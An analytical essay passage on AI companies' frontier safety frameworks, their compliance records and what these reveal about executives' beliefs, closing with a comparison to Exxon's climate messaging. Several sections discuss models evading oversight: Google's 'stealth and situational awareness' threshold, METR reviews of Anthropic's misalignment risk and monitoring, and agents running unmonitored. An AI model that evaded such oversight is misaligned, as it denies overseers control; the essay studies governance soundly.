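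Amazon has no category for loss of control. Its leaders may have thought the risk too remote to plan for. Or they may have taken it seriously but assumed that any model able to escape control would cross the research threshold first, so a separate category would add nothing. They could also have believed that a company with stronger models would encounter the problem before Amazon.

These beliefs predict different behaviour. If the leaders were counting on the research threshold, Amazon should test for deception and sabotage as its models approach it. If they thought the risk too remote, Amazon should do little until a regulator requires more. If they were relying on Amazon's distance from the frontier, it should add the category as its models catch up. The omission alone is weak evidence for any of these beliefs, because Microsoft left the category out in the same month.

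The February 2025 text still seems to be the only public version, although Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year. When Amazon assessed a later model, Nova 2 Lite, it described the framework as covering the same three risks. Amazon has signed the EU Code, so the version it gives the AI Office should cover loss of control. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* publicly lists loss of control as one of three risk areas, even though Meta did not sign the Code. This comparison is imperfect too, because California's law also covers models that evade control.

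Amazon's framework also promises less than the company agreed to in Seoul. There, Amazon committed, in extreme cases, not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Its framework rules out only deploying such a model. Leaving out development matters a great deal for automated research, which a company would most naturally do internally before any release. It matters less for weapons, because outsiders can't misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it.

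An executive who thinks danger begins when outsiders get access would write the promise this way, and that view fits the rest of the document. An executive who sees the internal danger but doesn't want the promise to constrain the researchers would also write it this way. The second executive should still limit and monitor the use of such a model inside Amazon, but the first would see little reason to.

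Recent statements suggest that the emphasis on release was deliberate. An Amazon spokesperson said that companies should release models only when they are safe, but did not call for a slowdown (Reuters, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). Two months later, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, *Get the foundation right*, 2026).

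Amazon's promise not to deploy has become harder to keep since the company made it. In 2025 Amazon had a family of Nova models and could have held one back with little harm to its business. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported that the company was dropping most of them to concentrate on a single new frontier model. If Amazon repeats the promise in its next framework, that will be better evidence of its executives' beliefs about risk than the original promise was.

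### Google's comparisons with its rivals

Google's version 3.1 dates from April 2026, so the EU Code and California's law account for much more of its content. But no rule required Google to justify a release by pointing to other companies' models. When a model has crossed a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind may consider what rival models can already do before deciding whether to release it. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival offers a similar model with few safeguards.

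The reasoning is sound for a single company but troubling when all of them rely on it. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack is negligible before any company releases a capable model, 2% after the first release, and 0.1 percentage points higher after each further release. Once five companies have each released a model, the chance is 2.4%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, even though the five releases together created nearly all of it.

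An executive could approve the clause because he thinks the 2% is really close to zero and wants permission to release. Another could approve it because he thinks the danger is grave but already out in the world, so that waiting would put Google at a great disadvantage and protect almost nobody. If Google reached a threshold first, with no comparable rival, the clause would not help justify a release, and only the executive who takes the danger seriously would have a reason to wait. He should also favour laws that bind every company, since rivals would then have to wait too.

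Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks, so Google's clause is weaker evidence about its leaders in particular.

Google does not list rivals' models as a consideration for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. That makes sense, because a criminal whom Google turns away can use another company's model, whereas a misaligned model at Google adds a separate danger. Whoever drafted these passages seems to have thought about how the two risks differ. Google can still call its security adequate for either risk if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

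Elsewhere Google DeepMind writes that certain safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". These documents rarely come so close to stating plainly a belief about whether harm can be prevented. For the theft of model weights, the claim is largely correct unless Google alone has the relevant capability, since a thief needs only one copy and will go to the least protected company.

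A leader who sincerely held this view would press for a common security standard and strictly protect any model that nobody else could match, while one who wanted an excuse not to spend the money would do neither. The remark could also be an argument for regulation aimed at competitors, in which case we would expect Google to lobby for rules that it already meets and its competitors don't.

More surprisingly, Google recommends stronger security for a model that substantially speeds up AI research than for one that helps with CBRN weapons, and stronger still for one that could fully automate the work of the company's research teams. It accepts that the strictest level may have "substantial innovation costs". Somebody at Google evidently thinks that losing control of automated AI research could be catastrophic.

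But Google justifies the lower level partly by saying that the people who would gain most from help with a CBRN weapon are unlikely to be able to break into Google. Google also doesn't have to spend anything on the strictest level until a model needs it, and it says the whole field must adopt that level. If Google started building that level of security early, and alone, the ranking would look much more like conviction.

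### A threshold for stealth

Version 3.1 also has a new level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its own deployment, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The EU Code explains why there is a category of this kind, but not why Google has to rule out the danger to keep a model below this level. By contrast, a model reaches Google's CBRN threshold only if it provides real help.

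In the previous version, Google called its misalignment levels illustrative and gave no criteria for acceptable risk. The new level triggers periodic risk assessments, which cover high-risk uses inside the company, and extra safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Google's leaders may have concluded that models with these abilities were close, or its lawyers may have thought that an illustrative threshold would not satisfy the AI Office, which gained enforcement powers over new models four months later.

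The level is hard to use as evidence because it is hard to apply. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and points out that outsiders can't tell which tests would decide whether a model has reached it. Google can also accept a model that has these abilities if it judges the model very unlikely to be disposed to use them harmfully. If Google published its tests, or announced that a model had reached the level and described what it did next, it would be more convincing that its leaders saw the danger approaching. If no model ever officially reached the level, that would suggest the level exists for the regulator.

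### Microsoft's time horizon

Microsoft limits its framework to capabilities that could emerge in the "short-to-medium term" and leaves "longer-term or more speculative" ones to research. The Seoul commitments contain no such limit. The obvious reading is that Microsoft's leaders think the most extreme risks are distant. They may also worry about those risks but see no point in setting thresholds for capabilities that nobody can yet measure.

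Microsoft never says how many years it means, and the limit excludes less than it seems to. The list includes advanced autonomy, whose critical level is a model that can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft could list autonomy without expecting a model to reach that level soon, but a drafter who wanted to keep out everything that sounds like science fiction is unlikely to have included autonomy.

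The EU Code requires Microsoft to estimate when its models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and those dates would help most here. If Microsoft gave the AI Office a date 15 years away, its leaders probably think the extreme risks are remote. If the date was two years away, they left out the speculative capabilities for some other reason, and Microsoft's research budget might show whether researchers are actually doing the work it assigns them.

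### Promises to pause

In February 2025, readers should have disregarded Microsoft's promise to pause if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk as evidence of its executives' beliefs, because every company that signed the Seoul commitments had promised something similar. The promise is more informative now because other companies have backed away from theirs.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute is an advocacy body, and the index grades companies partly on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Seven outside experts graded the companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They gave Anthropic a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google a C. The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

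Its reviewers report many of the same faults that SaferAI does, including thresholds without numbers and unclear authority to stop a release. The two assessments are only partly independent, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The finding about pauses is easier to check. In version 3.1, for instance, Google requires adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to outsiders, but explicitly does not require them before it develops the model further.

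Leaders would drop such a pledge if they had become less worried, or if they were as worried as ever but no longer believed that one company's pause would help. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause, but all three add the condition that competitors stop too, on terms everyone can verify. This position fits the second explanation, but it is also easy to take, because an executive with no worries could endorse a pause on those terms and expect never to begin one.

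Microsoft's unconditional promise to pause is therefore unusual, but an executive who was sure that safeguards would always keep up with the risk could make it without expecting to pause. The wording hints at such confidence, since saying that the pause would last until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" seems to assume that they will. Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models, so it would still have products to offer while its own were on hold.

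An executive who expected to need the pause would decide in advance which test results should trigger it, who could order it over the product teams' objections, and what to tell customers. Microsoft's public framework covers part of this with its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. It has no thresholds for the two newer categories, so a pause there would depend entirely on the judgment of the executives in charge at the time.

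## Do the companies do what the documents say?

Nobody can test Microsoft's promise to pause until it has a model that would require one. But AI companies have made many other promises that can already be tested, and outsiders have checked some of them. If a company breaks a promise, its leaders may never have meant it, or they may have meant it and failed to keep it. Organisations often depart from their own policies for reasons that have little to do with anyone's beliefs.

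Sociologists call this decoupling: a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the policy's stated goal.

### Why organisations adopt policies they don't follow

*Institutionalized Organizations* (John Meyer and Brian Rowan, 1977), the classic account, argues that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because other people expect a properly run organisation to have them. Meeting that expectation brings legitimacy, and with it money, recruits and some protection from criticism. But the procedures often fit badly with daily work. An organisation can avoid the conflict by keeping the procedures on paper, letting staff work as before, and not inspecting the results too closely.

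This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan stressed that such organisations rely on good faith, with managers assuming that staff follow the procedures and outsiders assuming that managers check. A chief executive could sincerely but mistakenly believe that a safety framework governs his company's releases.

Vague laws encourage the same behaviour. Lauren Edelman, in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), studied how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work but specified little of what an employer had to do. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which were visible signs of compliance but left managers with most of their old discretion. Edelman argued that these responses then influenced what people regarded as compliance. California's SB 53 gives AI companies a similar opportunity,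 because it doesn't specify how good their thresholds or safeguards must be.

James Westphal and Edward Zajac measured the gap between what companies announce and what they do in corporate finance. Their 1994 study followed 570 of the largest American corporations over about two decades and looked at long-term incentive plans, which tie executives' pay to the company's later performance. Many companies adopted a plan and then used it little or not at all. In later work, Westphal and Zajac found that investors rewarded companies for adopting such plans even when the companies didn't use them. They also found that companies were more likely to announce a share buyback and not carry it out when the chief executive had more power over the board. If publishing a safety framework earns trust in the same way, a company gets much of the benefit before it follows the framework.

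Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish two kinds of gap. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't do what its policy says. An AI company would be doing this if it promised to test whether its models could help someone build biological weapons and never ran the tests. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows its policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. This would happen if the company ran every test it had promised but the tests couldn't detect a dangerous model. Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling is becoming more common, because auditors and regulators have made it harder to ignore a written policy.

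### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included red-teaming, security for model weights and public reporting. Nine more companies signed later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

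OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22 and Amazon 20. The average was 16, and Apple came last with four. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the commitments. Google was one of two companies to show that it had given its trust and safety staff real authority, by making their assessments part of its pre-launch process.

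The companies did worst on security for model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon seem to have met one each. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Less than two months after their cut-off date, Amazon published its framework, which included the long list of security measures that SaferAI rated highly. Amazon is unlikely to have built them all in that time.

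A high score can overstate what a company does. The researchers used only the companies' own disclosures, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice it didn't follow. They also gave credit for good steps even when the company's other actions undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. Many companies also got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they don't make models that produce either.

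The study is therefore better at finding companies that kept quiet than companies that did nothing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including all five companies named above, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the early signatories' business better. That seems plausible, since Apple had plenty of money and staff.

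### The missing frameworks

The Seoul commitments are much simpler to check, because each signatory either published a framework by February 2025 or didn't. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published documents, twelve of the twenty signatories had one in December 2025. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document was what the companies had promised. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2026, so the other eight had apparently still not published what they promised more than a year after the deadline.

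These are plain breaches of a promise, but they are weak evidence of what executives believe about risk. Most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, and the remaining company had little need for a policy on frontier models. Mistral signed the EU Code, so it must give the AI Office a framework even if it never publishes one.

A company can also do safety work without publishing a policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) mentions that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did not sign the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence. It did not publish the results, so someone who judged DeepSeek's leaders by their public documents would not know about these tests.

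### Amazon's tests of Nova Premier

Amazon's framework requires the company to test a frontier model against the framework's thresholds before release. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* describes how Amazon did this in 2025 for Nova Premier, then its most capable model. Amazon combined automated benchmarks with human testing in all three of the framework's risk areas. Two outside groups reviewed part of the evidence, Nemesys Insights for CBRN weapons and METR for automated AI research. Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release.

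Some of the results Amazon published were unflattering. Nemesys gave the model 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. In simulated research projects run by AI agents, automated judges flagged behaviour for review in 56% of scenarios, compared with 33% for an earlier model. Amazon wrote that none of it crossed a threshold.

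Amazon closely followed its framework, even before California could fine companies for not following theirs. It's less clear that the tests would have caught a dangerous model. A model crosses Amazon's threshold only if its help lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so it can answer dozens of questions it ought to refuse and still pass. METR noticed that Amazon's safety filters were on during some of the tests. It recommended repeating those tests with the filters off, in case the filters had hidden what the model could do. For cyberattacks, Amazon relied on its own security teams.

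Amazon also gave up little by following the framework. METR found that the model's solutions to research tasks either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solutions, so the model was never close to that threshold. The evaluation is good evidence that Amazon's safety researchers took the job seriously and reported results that were awkward for the company. But its senior executives only had to approve the release of a model that had passed, which they would have done whatever they believed about the risks.

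### Two disputed releases

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Critics complained that the card omitted the results of testing under Google's own framework. At the end of April Google published a fuller version, which reported that the model had not reached any of the framework's thresholds but had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks.

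In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that its own staff and outside testers rigorously checked its models, including this one, for safety. It had earlier defended the delay by calling the March release experimental.

Both sides could be right about the facts. The Seoul text calls for public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, and it doesn't specify whether an experimental release to the public counts. Google had apparently done the tests, but it put off telling anyone the results while it was racing to catch up with OpenAI. A leader who was very worried about cyberattacks but satisfied with the results could have made that choice, and so could one who regarded the report as paperwork.

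In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having reached the High cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework called for at that level. If so, the group argued, OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework.

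OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In its safety report on the model, it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal unaided for a long time. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy.

This is a sensible distinction, since losing control of a model that hacks well is less worrying if it can't work alone for long. But OpenAI announced its reading of the rule at the same time as the model that depended on it. Even a determined critic will struggle to prove a breach when the company writes the rule, interprets it and decides whether a model meets it. Only California's Attorney General can take such a case to court. A similar complaint about a later model would have to rely on the looser wording of OpenAI's governance framework.

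### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed its promise before having to fulfill it. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves has moved to the recommendations.

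Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It will then wait until its own are at least as good.

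The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund describe an escape clause that, in the 2023 version, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they also think Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

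Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". An executive who expects never to reach a threshold loses nothing by leaving the promise in place. Anthropic's leaders gave up a well-known promise and took considerable criticism for it. This suggests that they expected the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to matter fairly soon, but it's much weaker evidence about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

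The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not yet reached the higher thresholds, because finding that one had would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop alone. That would have greatly harmed the company and, he thought, brought little benefit to the public. He doesn't think Anthropic's judgments were unreasonable. Karnofsky was arguing for the new policy, so he had a reason to emphasise the old one's faults, but people rarely volunteer that their employer had an incentive to misjudge danger.

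Suppose an executive would pay $100 million to prevent the harm a model might do if it has crossed a threshold in her company's safety document, and that the response the document requires would prevent all of that harm. If she thinks the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is *p*, declaring that it has is worthwhile when the response costs less than *p* × $100 million.

| Required response | Cost | She declares the threshold crossed if *p* is above |
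|---|---|---|
| Extra filters | $10 million | 10% |
| A pause | $70 million | 70% |

If she puts *p* at 40%, she will declare the threshold crossed under the first rule but not under the second, even though her belief is the same. A company's statement that a model is "below the threshold" therefore depends on what the company has promised to do if a model crosses it, as well as on the company's view of the model. The stricter the promise, the less readers can infer about that view from the statement.

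### What METR found at Anthropic

Version 3.0 replaces the promise with more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models. It has promised to disclose when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if its rivals' models are just as risky. Under the February text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks give the chief executive no such role, so a Risk Report is better evidence of what a chief executive was at least willing to endorse.

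METR has reviewed parts of these reports. In May, it found that the first one did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). The policy did not yet require an outside review, so Anthropic had voluntarily exposed itself to this criticism.

The second report came out in August. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

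Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

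Anthropic wrote the report it had promised and let outsiders criticise it, but METR doubted that the exercise could achieve its purpose. This looks like means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a policy without achieving the policy's goal. If the next models are much more capable, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will no longer hold.

In November, after getting much greater access, METR published two more documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

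The two versions of the August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was speeding it up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The factor of two mattered because version 3.0 of the policy had set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of that threshold among the changes to the policy since February.

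The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't a lie, but it left out a doubt the company had written down elsewhere that month. Readers seldom get to compare a published risk statement with the private one behind it, and in this case Anthropic expressed more confidence in the published one.

Outside readers still can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions don't show whether Anthropic fears a race, because a company that only wanted to win one would also want to keep such information secret.

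Anthropic also disclosed lapses that outsiders would probably not have discovered. The August report revealed that the company had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists another lapse, in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

### What a breach reveals about belief

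The classifier gap suggests that not every failure is a sign of disbelief. It affected protections against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had spent years working on. In version 3.0, the company promises to maintain or improve those protections whatever competitors do. If Anthropic's leaders believed in any of their safeguards, they believed in these, yet part of the system failed for most of a year without anyone noticing.

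At least four things could lead a company to depart from its framework, and they tend to leave different traces.

| Cause | What a reader would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Leaders don't believe in the risk | The company skips even cheap safeguards and doesn't repair a lapse once it knows about it |
| Competition | Breaches cluster around rivals' launches; leaders support rules that would bind everyone |
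| Weak capacity | Lapses turn up even where the company has invested most, and it fixes them |
| Internal conflict | Safety staff follow the policy while product teams work around it; some staff complain or resign |

Competition is the best explanation for Google's late report on Gemini, but a conflict between the people who ran the tests and those who set the launch date could also explain it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. For most of the signatories that never published a framework, the most likely explanation is weak capacity or lack of interest. Anthropic's change of policy is consistent with competition, the reason Anthropic gave. Leaders with very different views of the danger could have acted the same way in these cases.

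Kept promises are just as hard to interpret. Since January 2026, a large developer that ignores its framework has risked a penalty in California, so a company has good reason to run the tests even if its leaders don't believe in the risks. Compliance is stronger evidence of what leaders believe if it came before the law, as Amazon's tests of Nova Premier did, and stronger still if the company lost something by complying. Amazon, Google and OpenAI all went ahead with the releases described here, so none of these cases shows a company giving up a product because its framework required it.

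### Can talk bind a company later?

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that a company's statements about social responsibility often describe what it would like to become. A gap between these statements and current practice is then normal and not necessarily hypocritical. It can even be useful, because once managers have announced an ideal in public, employees, customers and critics can hold them to it. If critics punished every gap, companies would promise only what they already did.

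Anthropic's history suggests, up to a point, that companies do what their documents say. Anthropic says its original policy pushed it to develop better filters for chemical and biological risks by requiring them for more capable models. It began using the stricter safeguards in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Laws now require such documents, so a company that doesn't follow its own can face action by a regulator, where before it risked only its reputation.

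But the promise to pause, in the same policy, did not bind Anthropic. The filters were difficult to build but affordable. A pause might have lost Anthropic its place at the front of the field, and its leaders changed the text before they had to decide whether to pause. Stating an aspiration seems to influence what companies do when the aspiration is within reach. That is a benefit, but it leaves out the situations that a safety framework most needs to cover.

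If published commitments do bind a company, its later conduct is weaker evidence of what its leaders believed when they approved them. An executive might have approved a framework in 2024 mainly to please a government. By 2026 he might be paying for an expensive testing programme because his staff expect it, his customers ask about it and California can fine the company for dropping it. The programme would look like proof that he had been worried all along. Even if he is worried by 2026, he may have become so only after reading two years of test results.

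## How well did public documents reveal executives' beliefs in other industries?

Outsiders can't tell when an executive became worried without private records from the time. They rarely have these for AI companies, but they have them for oil and tobacco companies because journalists and litigants obtained internal files. In other industries, researchers have compared executives' public statements with their companies' conduct, or inferred what executives believed from what they did with their own money.

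### Exxon's files and its advertisements

In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon documents about climate change. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of cherry-picking and challenged people to read all the documents and make up their own minds. In response, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents, including "advertorials", essay-like advertisements that Mobil and later ExxonMobil bought on the opinion page of the *New York Times*.

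For each document, they recorded whether it acknowledged that global warming was real and caused by people, doubted this, did both, or took no position. Because early doubts could be reasonable, they excused doubts about whether warming was real in documents from 1990 or before, and doubts about its human cause in documents from 1995 or before. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, first reached these two conclusions in 1990 and 1995.

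| Type of document | Dates | Number | Took a position | Share of those that acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal | 1977–2002 | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. One from 1997 included the words "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

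The 80% figure makes the internal documents look more one-sided than they were. Without the allowance for reasonable doubt, 61% of those that took a position both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming. A 1982 briefing, for example, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but also said there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun. Supran and Oreskes conclude that the advertorials presented only the doubts from this internal discussion to the public.

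The dates are a bigger problem for inferring beliefs. Only four of the 20 internal documents that state a position come from the years covered by the advertorials. Most of the others show what Exxon's staff thought around 1980, and people can change their minds in 20 years. But the evidence for warming grew stronger in that time, and the company's scientists continued to accept warming in their published papers, sometimes in the same year that an advertorial cast doubt on it.

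### Accurate forecasts and sceptical chief executives

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how accurately the company's scientists had predicted global warming. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers, dated 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were statistically consistent with that warming, depending on how they were counted. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections.

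They also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

By contrast, Exxon's chief executive Lee Raymond said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent".

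Both men may have believed what they said. The study shows clearly what Exxon's scientists knew, and that they told management. One of them, James Black, briefed the company's management committee in 1977, and the 1982 briefing circulated widely among managers. But a chief executive can hear his scientists' forecast and think it is wrong. The forecasts' later accuracy doesn't show what either man believed, because nobody in 1982 could know how they would turn out.

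A 1988 internal memo is better evidence of insincerity, at least by whoever adopted its advice. The forecasts show what the company had reason to believe, but the memo set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, which is evidence that somebody chose a message for its effect on the public.

### The company's reply

ExxonMobil has disputed the 2017 study. According to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, Vijay Swarup, a vice president, objected that Supran and Oreskes had compared Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's files, although the two companies were separate until 1999. He also objected that they had looked at a tiny share of the advertorials, from a collection compiled by Greenpeace.

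In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes widened the search to 1,448 advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with climate change. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt and 21% acknowledged human-caused warming. The merged company placed 16 of the 39 after 1999, and 12 of those expressed doubt. These results largely answer the complaint about sampling and show that the merged company contradicted its own scientists.

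Swarup's point about the merger still matters for the 1990s, because Exxon's files can't show what Mobil's executives believed. In their *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), Supran and Oreskes cite a 1983 Mobil report which warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could raise the earth's temperature, and also noted "considerable scientific uncertainty". The report shows that Mobil knew about the problem, but not how seriously its leaders took it in 1997.

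ExxonMobil also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor, to review the study. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she objected that the people classifying the documents knew the study's purpose. One of them, Oreskes, had tweeted two years earlier that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. Neuendorf added that classifying documents can't establish how they affected readers.

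Both criticisms are fair. The two researchers agreed on 89% of the documents that both classified, but that doesn't rule out a shared bias. Still, the bias would have to be very large to produce the gap between 83% and 12%, and the researchers say Swarup did not challenge any of their findings about the 187 documents. The criticism about readers applies to the claim that the company misled people, but not to the finding that its advertorials differed from its research.

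In 2023 an ExxonMobil spokesman said that the company's understanding of climate science had developed along with everyone else's, and that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. He pointed to a 2019 case in which New York's attorney general failed to prove that the company had deceived investors (Michigan Public, *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt*, 2023). She had accused it of announcing one cost of carbon for its planning while using lower figures internally. ExxonMobil argued that the figures measured different things, and it won. The case shows that a gap between public and private figures is weak evidence of deception unless both measure the same thing. It doesn't settle whether the advertorials were honest, since the judge noted that it was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

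The advertorials changed after 2004. Fifteen of the later ones acknowledged human-caused warming, but 14 did so only implicitly, for example by discussing how to cut emissions. Thirteen used the word "risk". *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) identifies risk as a recurring theme in the company's public language. The word lets a company support precautions without saying how likely the harm is. In a 2000 report, ExxonMobil wrote that climate change "may pose a legitimate long-term risk", but also that science could not confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels. AI frameworks also use the word often, and readers can learn just as little from it about probability.

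### Tobacco executives under oath

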